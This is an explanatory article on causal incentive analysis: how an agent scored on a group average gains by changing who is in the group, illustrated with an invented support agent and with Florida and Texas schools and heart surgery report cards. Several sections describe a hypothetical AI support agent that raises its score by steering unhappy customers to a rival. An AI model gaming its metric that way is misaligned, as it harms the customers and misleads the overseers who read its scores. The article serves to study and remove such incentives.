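# Removing an agent's incentive to change who belongs to the group it is scored on, using causal incentive analysis

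## Scores that depend on who is counted, and the causal diagrams used to study them

Many organisations rate a service, a school or a piece of software by averaging some outcome over a group of people. A decision-maker can raise that average by improving the outcomes of people in the group or by changing who is in it. Causal incentive analysis uses graphs of cause and effect to find out when a decision-maker gains from changing the group, and how to rewrite the score so that the gain disappears. In this literature, an *agent* is any system that picks actions to optimise a score. The *scored group* is the set of people whose outcomes count towards the score, and *membership* is the variable that records who is in that group at the time of scoring.

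### What an average gains when someone leaves

Take an invented service with four users, Ana, Ben, Carla and Emil, who rate their satisfaction at 9, 9, 8 and 2 out of 10. The average is 7. If Emil cancels, the average over the remaining three is about 8.7, although nobody has become any happier with the service. In general, when a member with value $x$ leaves a group of $n$ people whose mean is $m$, the new mean is

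$$m' = \frac{nm - x}{n-1} = m + \frac{m - x}{n-1}.$$

The last fraction is positive exactly when $x < m$, so removing a member raises the average only when that member's score is below it. Whether the member is content doesn't matter. Once Emil has gone, Carla's 8 is below the new average, and her departure would raise it again, to 9. The gain from one departure shrinks as the group grows. For example, among a thousand users with a mean of 7, losing one who rates the service at 2 adds about 0.005. But if a tenth of those users rate it at 2, losing all of them raises the average to about 7.6.

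If the score were the group's total satisfaction instead, Emil's departure would lower it by 2 points. The problem described here applies to averages and other scores that adjust for group size.

Real indices move in this way. The American Customer Satisfaction Index surveys US consumers about the companies they use. In June 2016, it reported that satisfaction with fixed-line telephone service had risen 1.4 percent, to 70 on a 100-point scale, "as dissatisfied customers defect" (ACSI, 2016). The customers who stayed were about as satisfied as before. The index can rise like this without any phone company planning it. But when a system optimises the average and can also influence who leaves, it plans for such departures or does something that works like planning.

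Leaving membership out of the reward does not help. Suppose a designer defines the reward as the average satisfaction of current users, with no bonus for departures and no mention of them. Write $Y_i$ for the satisfaction of user $i$, and let $M_i$ be 1 if that user is present and 0 if not. The program then computes

$$S = \frac{\sum_i M_i Y_i}{\sum_i M_i},$$

and membership appears above and below the line. A learning system that tries actions and repeats the ones with higher scores will drift towards actions that shed low raters, even if it holds no data on departures at all. Withholding such data therefore fails as a remedy: departures change the score whether or not the system can observe them.

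### Structural causal models and nested counterfactuals

Separating the two routes means asking what the score would have been if an action had changed people's satisfaction but left their presence alone. That question mixes two situations, only one of which happens, so records of what happened cannot answer it by themselves. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, answer questions of this kind with a *structural causal model*, a construction they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has four parts:

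- *exogenous* variables, which stand for everything the model leaves unexplained;
- *endogenous* variables, which the model does explain;
- for each endogenous variable, a function that fixes its value from its direct causes and its own exogenous variable;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another.

All randomness in the model comes from the exogenous variables. Given their values, the functions determine every other variable. No variable may cause itself, directly or indirectly.

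Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, explain the operations on such a model with the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online. The choice affects students' test performance both directly and through attendance. An *intervention* sets one variable and leaves every other function unchanged, so the lecture goes online regardless of what would normally decide it. A *potential response* is the value another variable takes under the intervention, such as attendance if the lecture goes online. A *nested counterfactual* uses one potential response as an input to another, such as students' test performance if the lecture stayed in the hall but attendance were what it would have been online. This isolates the part of the effect that passes through attendance. A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as the one from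 lecture to attendance to test performance. If no directed path runs from one variable to another, intervening on the first cannot change the second. In this example, no directed path runs from the lecturer's choice to the number of students who fall ill, so the choice does not affect that number.

The same operations apply to membership. Suppose the invented service can close its telephone help line. Ana and the others would react as follows.

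| User | Satisfaction, line open | Satisfaction, line closed | Still a user after closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 9 | yes |
| Ben | 9 | 8 | yes |
| Carla | 8 | 7 | yes |
| Emil | 2 | 0 | no |

With the line open, everyone stays and the score is 7. Closing the line makes three people less happy and nobody happier, yet the score rises to 8 because Emil leaves. In the nested counterfactual, the line closes but membership is what it would have been with the line open. The score is then (9 + 8 + 7 + 0) / 4 = 6, so closing the line lowers the score by one point when membership is held fixed.

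That calculation needs a satisfaction figure for Emil after the closure. Nobody can survey him about a service he no longer uses, so the 0 comes from the model's function for his satisfaction. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid objected that deterministic functions like this one force modellers to specify relationships they may know nothing about, and that the choice can change the answer to a counterfactual question. Suppose, for example, that half of the low raters leave if the line closes and half leave if it stays open. In one model the same people leave either way; in another, those who leave after a closure are the ones who would have stayed had the line remained open. Both models predict the same result for every experiment, because each person lives through only one of the two decisions. But they put different people in the counterfactual group, so they can produce different scores.

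The comparison with an open line is also a choice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies agents that change people's reward functions, which are formal descriptions of what those people want. Under its definition, an agent influences a person's reward function if the function evolves differently (in distribution) from how it would have if the agent had done nothing. The same definition can be applied to group membership, with ordinary turnover as the baseline. But for a service that already runs a help line, "doing nothing" could mean leaving the line open or ceasing to pay for it, and these give different baselines.

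### The membership diagram

A *causal influence diagram* adds a decision-maker to a structural causal model. It is a graph of causal arrows, without cycles, that has three kinds of node: decision nodes, which the agent sets; utility nodes, whose sum the agent maximises; and nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node marks information that the agent has when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake (the decision) to improve a user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on physical activity, but the program can observe only the step count on a fitness tracker, so the only arrow into the decision comes from the step count. An arrow into a utility node means that the variable at its tail influences value directly, as *A Causal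 Markov Condition for Value* (2026) puts it for influence diagrams with causal semantics.

The graph shows only which variables affect which. Functions and probabilities quantify those effects, except at the decision node, where the agent must supply the function. This function is the agent's *policy*, a rule that takes what the agent observes, and possibly a random draw, and returns a decision. Choosing a policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, so we can apply every operation from the lecture example. An *optimal policy* maximizes expected utility.

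The help line example shows how much the optimal policy can depend on the information arrows. Suppose Emil can leave only if a rival provider covers his address, which happens with probability $p$. If the line closes and no rival does, he stays and rates the service at 0, and the score is 6. Closing the line therefore yields $8p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 2p$ on average, against 7 for keeping it open, so the optimal policy is to close it whenever $p$ exceeds one half. If the agent can see whether a rival covers the address, it can raise its expected score to $7 + p$ by closing the line only when Emil can leave.

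The basic membership diagram has four nodes: the decision, people's outcomes, membership, and the score, which is the utility node. One arrow runs from the decision to outcomes, because the agent's actions make people better or worse off. Another runs from the decision to membership, because the agent can change membership directly, for example by closing an account. A third runs from outcomes to membership, since unhappy people leave. Outcomes and membership each have an arrow into the score.

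Three directed paths lead from decision to score. The designer intended the first, which goes through outcomes alone. The second goes through membership alone, and the third goes through outcomes and then membership. On the third path, the agent makes someone's experience worse, the person leaves, and the average rises. A rule against closing accounts would block the second path but leave open the third, which Emil took. The formal test for an incentive to influence membership is whether there is a path of either of these last two kinds.

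In 2021, Everitt and colleagues drew their own version for a recommender system, in which the decision is which posts to show, the posts affect the user's opinion, and the opinion affects clicks, which are the utility. Their definitions allow the middle variable to be anything with finitely many values. It could be the membership of a four-person group, which has sixteen values, one for each possible set of people present. The empty group has no average, so the designer must stipulate a score for it.

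Changes in membership can be awkward to represent in causal influence diagrams. Departures can affect the satisfaction of the remaining users, for instance by shortening queues, and a graph without cycles can show this feedback only with separate nodes for earlier and later periods. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge in their 2019 paper that influence diagrams are poorly suited to cases where an earlier event determines the structure of a later part of the graph. For example, a user who leaves may have no later outcomes to draw. Decision trees handle such cases more flexibly but require much larger drawings.

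### From decision aid to prediction

Howard and Matheson invented influence diagrams to help people make hard decisions. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates the invention to the mid-1970s, while *From the Guest Editor* (Horvitz, 2005) dates it to the late 1970s. The founding paper, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), circulated as a technical report from 1981 but did not appear in a journal until 2005. It introduced a way to describe a decision problem that a computer could process and that people with little technical training could read. Influence diagrams replaced decision trees, which need a new branch for every choice and every chance event. Later researchers used the diagrams to find information that a decision-maker could safely ignore, which shortened the search for the best policy.

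The 2019 paper used the same graphs to ask what a system would benefit from learning or controlling, which the group described in 2021 as inverting the perspective. The analyst, who no longer makes the decision, draws the agent's situation from outside and works out what an optimal policy would do. Carey and colleagues point out that this requires no knowledge of how the agent works inside, only the assumption that it is capable enough to find what serves its goals. The 2019 paper admits that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defends it on the grounds that increasingly intelligent systems approach rational behaviour as a limit. The same paper notes that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on the facts, so an agent whose model of the world doesn't include members leaving the group sees no reason to plan for it.

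The analyst must also know the graph. Everitt and colleagues regard this as a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because many of the arrows follow from the designer's own choices. The arrow from membership to score follows from the decision to average over current users, but the arrows into membership depend on why people leave, which someone has to find out.

Researchers still use the diagrams for several purposes. *MONA* (2025) compares the incentives created by two ways of training a reinforcement learner. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) describes a method in which language-model agents draw diagrams of their own tasks before acting. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to formalise the problem of getting a system to report what it knows. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes this kind of incentive analysis as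 descriptive, meaning that it identifies what an agent has an incentive to do, given a causal graph. Removing the incentive requires changing the objective. Path-specific objectives do this by crediting an action only for effects that travel along permitted paths.

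## A support agent scored on the average satisfaction of its customers

In the earlier example, closing the help line both made people less happy and drove one of them away. A second invented example separates these effects. A software company has ten customers and an automated agent that answers their questions. Eight customers have a satisfaction of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other two have 0.3. At the end of the month, the company scores the agent on the average satisfaction of its current customers. The agent can take one of four actions.

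- *Do nothing.* Everyone stays and nobody's satisfaction changes. The score is (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.70.
- *Help.* Better answers add 0.05 to everyone's satisfaction, and the score is 0.75.
- *Discourage.* The agent points the two unhappy customers to a rival product, and they switch. Nobody's satisfaction changes, but the eight who remain average 0.80.
- *Recruit.* The agent brings in five new customers with a satisfaction of 0.95. The score is (7 + 4.75) / 15, or about 0.78.

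An agent that maximises this score will discourage customers. Helping would score higher only if it added more than 0.10 to the satisfaction of each of the ten customers, which is twice what it achieves. Recruiting scores second highest, although it does nothing for existing customers. Most companies would welcome five new customers and regret losing two, but in both cases the average rises because the mix of customers has changed.

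### Other ways to score the same customers

The company could replace the average with the total satisfaction of its customers, the satisfaction of the least satisfied customer, or the share of customers whose satisfaction is above 0.5.

| Action | Average | Total | Minimum | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.30 | 80% |
| Help | 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.35 | 80% |
| Discourage | **0.80** | 6.4 | **0.80** | **100%** |
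| Recruit | 0.78 | **11.75** | 0.30 | 87% |

The total falls when customers leave and rises when new ones join, however unhappy the new ones are. Recruiting five customers with a satisfaction of 0.1 each would raise it to 7.5, the same as helping all ten existing customers. Whether a departure lowers the total also depends on where the scale puts zero. If the company measured satisfaction from a neutral point of 0.5, each unhappy customer would count as −0.2, and losing both would raise the total from 2.0 to 2.4.

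Scoring the agent on minimum satisfaction gives it the largest reward for getting rid of the least happy customers, even though a designer might choose the minimum to protect them. Discouraging raises the minimum by 0.5, compared with 0.05 for helping. Both unhappy customers have to leave, since either one alone would keep the minimum at 0.3. Arrivals can't raise the minimum.

If the agent is scored on the share of customers above 0.5, its score rises when anyone at or below 0.5 leaves or anyone above 0.5 joins. Helping the two unhappy customers doesn't raise the score, because they only reach 0.35. Recruits at 0.55 would raise the share to 87 percent, just as recruits at 0.95 do, even though they would lower the average to 0.65.

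Helping does not come first under any of these rules. A more effective kind of help could come first under the average or the minimum. It could not come first under the total, because ten perfectly satisfied customers add up to 10, which is less than the 11.75 from recruiting. It could at best tie with discouraging under the share of customers above 0.5.

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its influence on that variable, taken apart from everything else it does, makes a difference to its utility. Everitt and colleagues gave the formal definition in 2021. Applied to membership $M$, it says that the incentive exists in a decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ (what the agent observes when it decides) if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

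$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{M_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

The right side is the expected utility of the optimal policy. The left side is the nested counterfactual with membership reset to its value under some other decision $d$. The 2021 definition does not specify which $d$. Carey and colleagues were more explicit a year earlier, requiring only that the two sides differ for some alternative decision.

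In the support example, the only optimal policy is to discourage, which has a utility of 0.80. Under "do nothing", all ten customers would have stayed. If the agent still discourages but membership is reset to those ten, the average is 0.70, because discouraging changed nobody's satisfaction. This is 0.10 lower than the optimal utility, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on membership. Its entire advantage over doing nothing comes from changing membership.

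Under the same test, the agent has an incentive on satisfaction, even though it leaves satisfaction alone. If $d$ is "do nothing", resetting satisfaction has no effect and the score stays at 0.80. But if $d$ is "help", the satisfaction of the eight remaining customers rises to 0.85, and so does the score. The definition therefore covers influence the agent could have used but did not, as well as influence it did use.

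The inequality also doesn't specify which side is larger. Suppose the agent could only do nothing or launch an upgrade that raises everyone's satisfaction by 0.1 but prices out one of the eight happy customers. The upgrade is optimal, with a score of 7.1 / 9, or about 0.79. With membership reset to all ten customers, the score would be 0.80. The two sides differ, so the incentive formally exists, even though the departure lowers the agent's score by about 0.01. Finding out whether an agent benefits from departures therefore also requires checking the sign of the difference.

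### Why a missing path rules the incentive out

A designer can often test for the incentive without any of these numbers. A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one choice of functions and probabilities for it produces that incentive. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if it has a directed path from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. The membership diagram has two such paths.

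One half of the proof shows that there can be no incentive without a directed path from decision to membership to utility. If there is no such path, then the stretch from decision to membership, the stretch from membership to utility, or both must be missing, since otherwise the two could be joined. If the first is missing, perhaps because every customer has a contract for the year and the company accepts no new ones, membership is the same under every decision, so resetting it to its value under $d$ changes nothing. If the second is missing, the reset may change membership but cannot change the score. In either case, the two sides of the definition are equal. The argument doesn't depend on how satisfied customers are or how readily they leave, so it holds for every model with that graph.

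The other half shows that wherever there is a path, some model produces the incentive. In the model used for the proof, the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which yields a utility of 1. If membership is reset to its value under decision 0, the rest of the path copies that 0 and utility falls to 0. Because utility changes, the incentive exists. So no test that uses the graph alone can correctly rule out the incentive when there is such a path, because it would be wrong about the copying model.

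But a copying model may not resemble the company's customers. Suppose all ten customers had a satisfaction of 0.7 and the agent could not recruit. The arrows would be the same as before, and discouraging would still make two people leave, but any group of these customers would average 0.7. Helping would be optimal, with a score of 0.75, and resetting membership would not change that score. The diagram therefore admits an incentive that this model does not have. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it. Carey suggests that the answer may resemble the known result that variables connected in a causal graph are statistically dependent in almost all models with that graph.

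A real support agent makes many decisions, and the incentive at one of them can depend on the others. Carey illustrates this with a lock that opens when two dials both show 9. The agent has an incentive to control the second dial only if the first decision sets its dial to 9, because otherwise the lock stays shut whatever happens next. The graphical test can still rule incentives out. The analyst treats every other decision as a chance variable and looks for a path from the remaining one. If there is none, no policy at the other decisions can create the incentive.

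*MONA* uses the criterion in this way to compare training methods. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, each action can affect reward through all the states that follow it, so the diagram admits an incentive on each of those states. The paper's proposed method rewards an action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval of it, which leaves no path through later states. A support agent trained this way gains nothing if a customer leaves next month. It could still gain if a customer leaves before the company scores the current step, or if the overseer approves of driving customers away.

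### Value of control

The incentive resembles *value of control*, an older idea from decision analysis. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could raise its expected utility by setting that variable directly. If the support agent could set membership directly, it could both help its customers and remove the two unhappy ones. It would then score at least 0.85, compared with the 0.80 it can reach now, so membership has positive value of control.

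Value of control reflects what an agent would like to control, whether or not it can. Carey and colleagues criticised the 2019 work on incentives for relying on it. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if none of its actions could cause that. Similarly, the annual contracts lock membership for the year, so the support agent's best action is to help, for a score of 0.75. The agent would still benefit from the power to remove people, so the value of control over membership remains positive. But it has no instrumental control incentive, because none of its actions affects membership.

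An instrumental control incentive can also be present when the value of control is zero. Suppose the agent could only do nothing or discourage. It would discourage and score 0.80. Letting it choose freely among the ten customers would not raise its score, because no group of them averages more than 0.80, so the value of control is zero. But resetting membership would lower its score to 0.70, so the instrumental control incentive is present.

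In a particular model, then, neither value of control nor an instrumental control incentive implies the other. But the graphical test for value of control requires only a directed path from the variable to utility, after the analyst has deleted any information links that an optimal policy can ignore. Every variable that passes the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive also passes this test.

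### Whether the agent intends its customers to leave

If a human support worker had sent the two customers to a rival, a manager would probably ask whether the worker intended to get rid of them. Researchers disagree about what it means for software to intend something. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a formal definition of intention as an open problem, and cites a standard textbook on multiagent systems that calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell".

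In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, were that other action also guaranteed to produce the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would not bother, so she intends them to grow. In the support example, if the two unhappy customers were certain to leave whatever the agent did, doing nothing would score 0.80, the same as discouraging, and helping would score 0.85, so by this definition the agent intends them to leave.

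The full definition accounts for agents that may have more than one reason, none of them sufficient alone, as when someone gives to charity partly to help and partly for the tax deduction. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative as good. They also let intention vary with circumstances beyond the agent's control. If one of the unhappy customers was about to move abroad and cancel anyway, the agent does not intentionally cause that departure, however much it gains. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could count such outcomes as intended.

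Carey calls this kind of intention *additive* because it gives a worse policy the benefits of the chosen one and checks whether the worse policy then does as well. A *subtractive* version removes the benefits from the chosen policy and checks whether its score falls to the level of the worse one. To compare "discourage" with "help", the subtractive test gives "discourage" the membership it would have had under "help". Its score drops to 0.70, below the 0.75 from helping, so the agent also meets the subtractive test for intention. The instrumental control incentive uses the same calculation, but any difference in score is enough for the incentive, while subtractive intention requires the loss to eliminate the chosen policy's whole advantage.

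Both kinds of intention have the same graphical criterion as the incentive, a directed path from decision to outcome to utility, but an agent can still have the incentive without the intention. In the upgrade example, the agent has a formal incentive on membership but does not intend to lose its happy customer. Doing nothing would score slightly worse, at 0.69, if her departure were guaranteed, whereas it would score 0.80, better than the upgrade, if the extra satisfaction were guaranteed. The agent therefore launches the upgrade only for the extra satisfaction. In this respect, intention fits the everyday idea of doing something on purpose better than the incentive does.

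Intention also depends on the agent's model of the world, while the incentive depends on how the world actually works. In an example that Ward and colleagues discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, a support agent might send what it believes is an ordinary product comparison, and two customers might leave because of it. If the agent's model has no link from that message to departures, it does not intend them, even though the diagram of the real situation contains the incentive.

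Beliefs are especially hard to attribute to agents that learn by trial and error and have no model of their surroundings. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a legal account of intent by the philosopher Antony Duff, in which a person who intends an outcome must want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Training can make such an agent more likely to repeat a rewarded action, but the paper questions whether this tendency amounts to a belief. A support agent of this kind might have learned that mentioning the rival product precedes higher scores without representing customers at all.

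Ward and colleagues offer a test that does not require looking inside the agent. The tester fixes the outcome in the environment and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. For the support agent, the tester would arrange for the two unhappy customers to leave whatever the agent does. If the agent then stopped recommending the rival and began to help the other customers, that would suggest it had recommended the rival to make the unhappy two leave. The test agrees with the belief-based definition if the agent responds optimally to every such change and prefers its chosen policy to the alternative only when that policy scores strictly higher.

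They apply the test to a program trained to play a video game in which it runs through a level to collect a coin at the far end. When earlier researchers put the coin in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behaviour. They also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When told to make a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user had said the word, but kept trying when the user said "apple".

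Another of their trials shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the result implies that the model had intended to teach the user, since it stopped once the user already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may instead have inferred from the extra sentence what the text was about, or that the sentence may have changed how the model weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. A test of the support agent would have the same problem. Telling it that two customers are about to cancel might trigger a routine for keeping customers, and the change in behaviour would then be little evidence of why it had recommended the rival.

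*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the definition by Ward and colleagues as behavioural rather than mentalistic, but then looks for intent in a system's design, asking whether an outcome is the reason for its architecture. That could change the verdict on the support agent, because its designer may have chosen the average for being easy to explain, without considering that customers might leave. The agent would then intend the two customers to leave, although nobody would have designed it for that purpose.

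### What the graph leaves open

The same diagram can describe an agent that drives customers away and one that helps them. Suppose the agent can't recruit, and the satisfaction of the two unhappy customers varies. Discouraging always scores 0.80, and helping scores more when their satisfaction is above 0.55. At 0.6, for example, helping scores 0.81, so an optimal agent helps everyone. The agent still has an incentive to change the membership, since also removing the two customers would raise the score to 0.85, but it can't do both. Because the diagram is the same in both cases, it can't show the level of satisfaction at which the agent switches from discouraging to helping.

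Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria do not measure the relative strength of different incentives. Measuring strength requires estimating a nested counterfactual, which cannot be done from data alone. Carey therefore expects researchers to need either extra independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test. A company with good experimental data might do better to skip the graph and directly estimate how each action affects departures.

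Customers also make decisions of their own. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that causal influence diagrams model a single agent in an otherwise random environment, while real systems deal with people and other programs that respond to them. Diagrams for several agents exist, but solving them soon becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. Carey similarly points out that if others can observe an agent's policy and respond strategically, the policy may affect the agent's utility by routes that the original graph does not show. Customers who learned that the company gets rid of its critics might start reporting higher satisfaction to keep their accounts, which would raise the score before the agent had recommended the rival to anyone.

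Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system. In their view, a measurement of it shows only how well a formal model fits the system. An example from Carey partly supports this. A Q-learner is a program that estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst treats the whole program as the agent and the actual reward as its utility, the later states of the world lie on a path from decision to utility, and the diagram admits an incentive to control them. If the analyst treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, with the estimate as its utility, those later states are no longer on that path. The program behaves the same way under either description. A company could likewise describe its support agent as maximising a predicted score, learned from months in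 which discouraging unhappy customers had raised its score. The diagram would then show no incentive to change who belongs to the group, but the agent would keep sending unhappy customers to the rival.

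## Schools and hospitals that influence whom they are measured on

The support company example included figures, but researchers have had to estimate from records how much schools and hospitals change the groups they are scored on. They studied teachers, surgeons and administrators, who have motives besides the score, so we can't infer from the estimates what a software agent would do in the same position.

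### Florida pupils in untested categories

In the 1996–97 school year, Florida introduced a statewide test of reading and mathematics. The state first used the results to identify low-performing schools, and in 1999 it began grading schools from A to F. The scores of pupils with speech or language impairments counted, but those of pupils in most other disability categories, including learning disabilities, did not. School staff had much discretion over which category a pupil was placed in, so a school could improve its result by teaching better or by moving weak pupils into an exempt category.

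```
school's decision ---> pupils' scores ---> school's result

school's decision ===> disability category ===> whose scores count ===> school's result
```

The double arrows mark the path through membership. A full diagram would also include an arrow from each pupil's earlier performance to the school's decision, because the school knows that performance when it decides.

In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) followed pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large Florida counties between 1991 and 1999, using about 4.3 million yearly records. Over that time the share of pupils in categories exempt from the test rose from 7.3 to 10.8 percent, but it had already reached 8.8 percent in the last year before the test was introduced.

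To separate the effect of the test from this trend, they compared each pupil with the same pupil in other years, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between children. Before they accounted for the trend, a pupil was 5.6 percentage points more likely to be in an exempt category once testing began. When they included a steady trend, the increase was about 1 point for better-off pupils and about 5 points for those poor enough to qualify for free school lunches. Testing began everywhere at once, so this design cannot fully separate a general rise due to testing from the effects of whatever else changed that year. The gap between the increases for poor and better-off pupils is more reliable, because it stayed just under 4 points in the six counties however they modelled the trend. In the two counties that also had earlier test scores, however, it fell to 1.6 points in the strictest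 model.

Fourth grade was the first grade in which scores had consequences for the school, so it offers another check. Among third-graders with no exempt disability, the share who moved into an exempt category the following year rose from 2.7 to 2.9 percent after testing began. No other elementary grade showed a significant change. The whole increase came from poorer pupils, whose rate rose from 3.3 to 3.8 percent, or one extra child in every 200. These rates count only one year's new classifications, while the 5 points refer to everyone in an exempt category, so the figures need not match. But they differ enough that the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

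Figlio and Getzler describe two other working papers from 2002 with similar findings. In Chicago, Brian Jacob found that low-achieving pupils in struggling schools were the most likely to enter special education. In Texas, Julie Cullen and Randall Reback calculated how much a school would gain from exempting more pupils, using the pass rates required for each official rating. Schools with more to gain were more likely to increase exemptions. But Choi points out in *Included To Be Excluded* that the effects were moderate, and that Cullen and Reback did not find the same relationship for the number of exemptions.

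### Counting everyone in Texas

An obvious remedy is to count the pupils whom schools have been leaving out, as Texas began to do in 1999. The state rated its schools on dropout rates, attendance and the share of pupils who passed the state test, but it had ignored the scores of pupils in special education. Once it counted those scores, moving a weak pupil into special education would no longer be enough to keep a low score out of the rating.

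However, the new rule applied only to pupils who took the test. A committee of school staff and the pupil's parents could still exempt a special-education pupil from the test, so a school could influence its score at this later step by affecting which pupils were counted.

Choi measured the response with state records from 1996 to 2002. The reform put more pressure on schools with many special-education pupils, so Choi compared changes in outcomes at those schools with changes at schools that had few. The main sample included only pupils who were in special education before the reform, because schools might have changed whom they placed there afterwards. For every additional 10 percentage points of special-education pupils in a school, the share of those pupils who took the tests fell by 7.3 points in reading and 7.0 points in mathematics. Pupils with low earlier scores were the most likely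 to miss the tests.

Meanwhile, the average score of the special-education pupils who took the tests rose by about 0.1 standard deviations for the same 10-point difference between schools. This gain disappeared when Choi compared pupils only with their own earlier scores, so it had come from the change in who was tested. A state official looking at the average would have concluded that the reform was working. Score trends had already differed slightly between the two kinds of school before 1999, but that would not explain why the gain disappeared in Choi's second comparison.

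The remedy may still have weakened the incentive it targeted, since the share of Texas pupils in special education began to fall after 1999. In 2001 the state banned most exemptions, but it also introduced an alternative test for special-education pupils and left its results out of the ratings. Schools could now give weak pupils the alternative test instead of an exemption, and participation in the main test did not recover.

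High schools could also avoid a low score if weak pupils left before the exam. Ratings depended on a tenth-grade exam, and pupils in special education could legally leave in ninth grade. Choi estimates that low-scoring pupils became 2.5 percentage points more likely to drop out before tenth grade for each additional 10 percentage points of pupils in special education. Cloaking Inequity's *Accountability Texas-style* (2012) summarises an earlier study by Julian Vasquez Heilig and Linda Darling-Hammond, which combined pupil records with interviews in a large urban Texas district. The study also found that schools excluded low achievers from testing and eventually from school. Elementary pupils' gains on the state test did not appear on a second test that carried no consequences for the schools.

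Choi found that the effects on pupils lasted. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a high school's pupils who were in special education, the share of special-education pupils who graduated fell by 0.7 percentage points and the share of them working in their late twenties fell by 1.2 points.

*When Does Accountability Work?*, by Deming and colleagues in Education Next, reports long-term gains under the Texas ratings for pupils at schools that risked falling below the minimum standard. The schools that exempted their low scorers were mainly higher-performing ones hoping for a better rating, and the exempted pupils later earned less and were less likely to have completed college. In Florida, by contrast, Figlio and Getzler found more reclassification at high-poverty schools. Which schools exclude pupils seems to depend on where the rewards and penalties fall.

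The federal No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, required schools to count pupils with disabilities and to test at least 95 percent of the pupils in each group. This minimum leaves the causal path through group membership in place but limits how much a school can gain from it. Suppose 60 of a school's 100 pupils would pass. Keeping 14 of the others out of the test would raise the pass rate to about 70 percent, while keeping out five, the most the rule allows, would raise it to only 63 percent. The minimum does not count pupils who have already left the school.

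The Florida and Texas data can't be used to test the federal rule, because Figlio and Getzler's records end in 1999 and Choi's test data in 2002. But Figlio and Getzler did predict two ways schools might get around it. Pupils with disabilities could receive extra time, so a school would still benefit from classifying a weak pupil as disabled. And because these pupils had to reach the same standard as everyone else, a school could raise the disabled group's results by adding able pupils with mild dyslexia to it. This would change who belonged to one of the groups the school was scored on, even if the school's overall average stayed the same.

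### Heart surgery and risk adjustment

Hospitals have more direct control than schools over whom they are measured on, because surgeons decide whom to operate on. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, an operation that reroutes blood around blocked heart arteries. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both hospital and surgeon figures in November of that year.

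Both states adjusted the figures for risk. Statisticians used patients' recorded characteristics to predict how many would die, then accounted for that prediction when comparing hospitals. In the diagram, the double arrows again mark the path through membership, and risk adjustment adds the last line.

```
hospital's decision ---> quality of care ---> deaths ---> published rate

hospital's decision ===> who has surgery ===> deaths ===> published rate

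hospital's decision ---> who has surgery ---> expected deaths ---> published rate
```

A very sick patient is likely to add to a hospital's actual deaths, but also raises its expected deaths. If the prediction were exactly right for every patient, a hospital of average quality would gain nothing on average by turning anyone away. Risk adjustment therefore works by offsetting the causal path through actual deaths with the path through expected deaths. Both paths through membership remain, so an error in the prediction brings the incentive back.

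Suppose a hospital operates on 100 patients and three die, which is the number expected. It then considers operating on ten more. Based on their records, each has a 10 percent risk of death, but the surgeon can see that their diabetes is unusually severe and puts the risk at 20 percent. If the surgeon is right, operating on all ten adds two deaths on average but raises the expected number by only one. The hospital would then have five deaths against four expected, or 25 percent more than expected.

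*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. It used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, on elderly patients who had a heart attack or bypass surgery between 1987 and 1994. It measured how ill patients were by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year. By these measures, publishing the figures shifted bypass surgery towards healthier patients, who were 3.7 to 5.3 percent less ill than bypass patients would otherwise have been.

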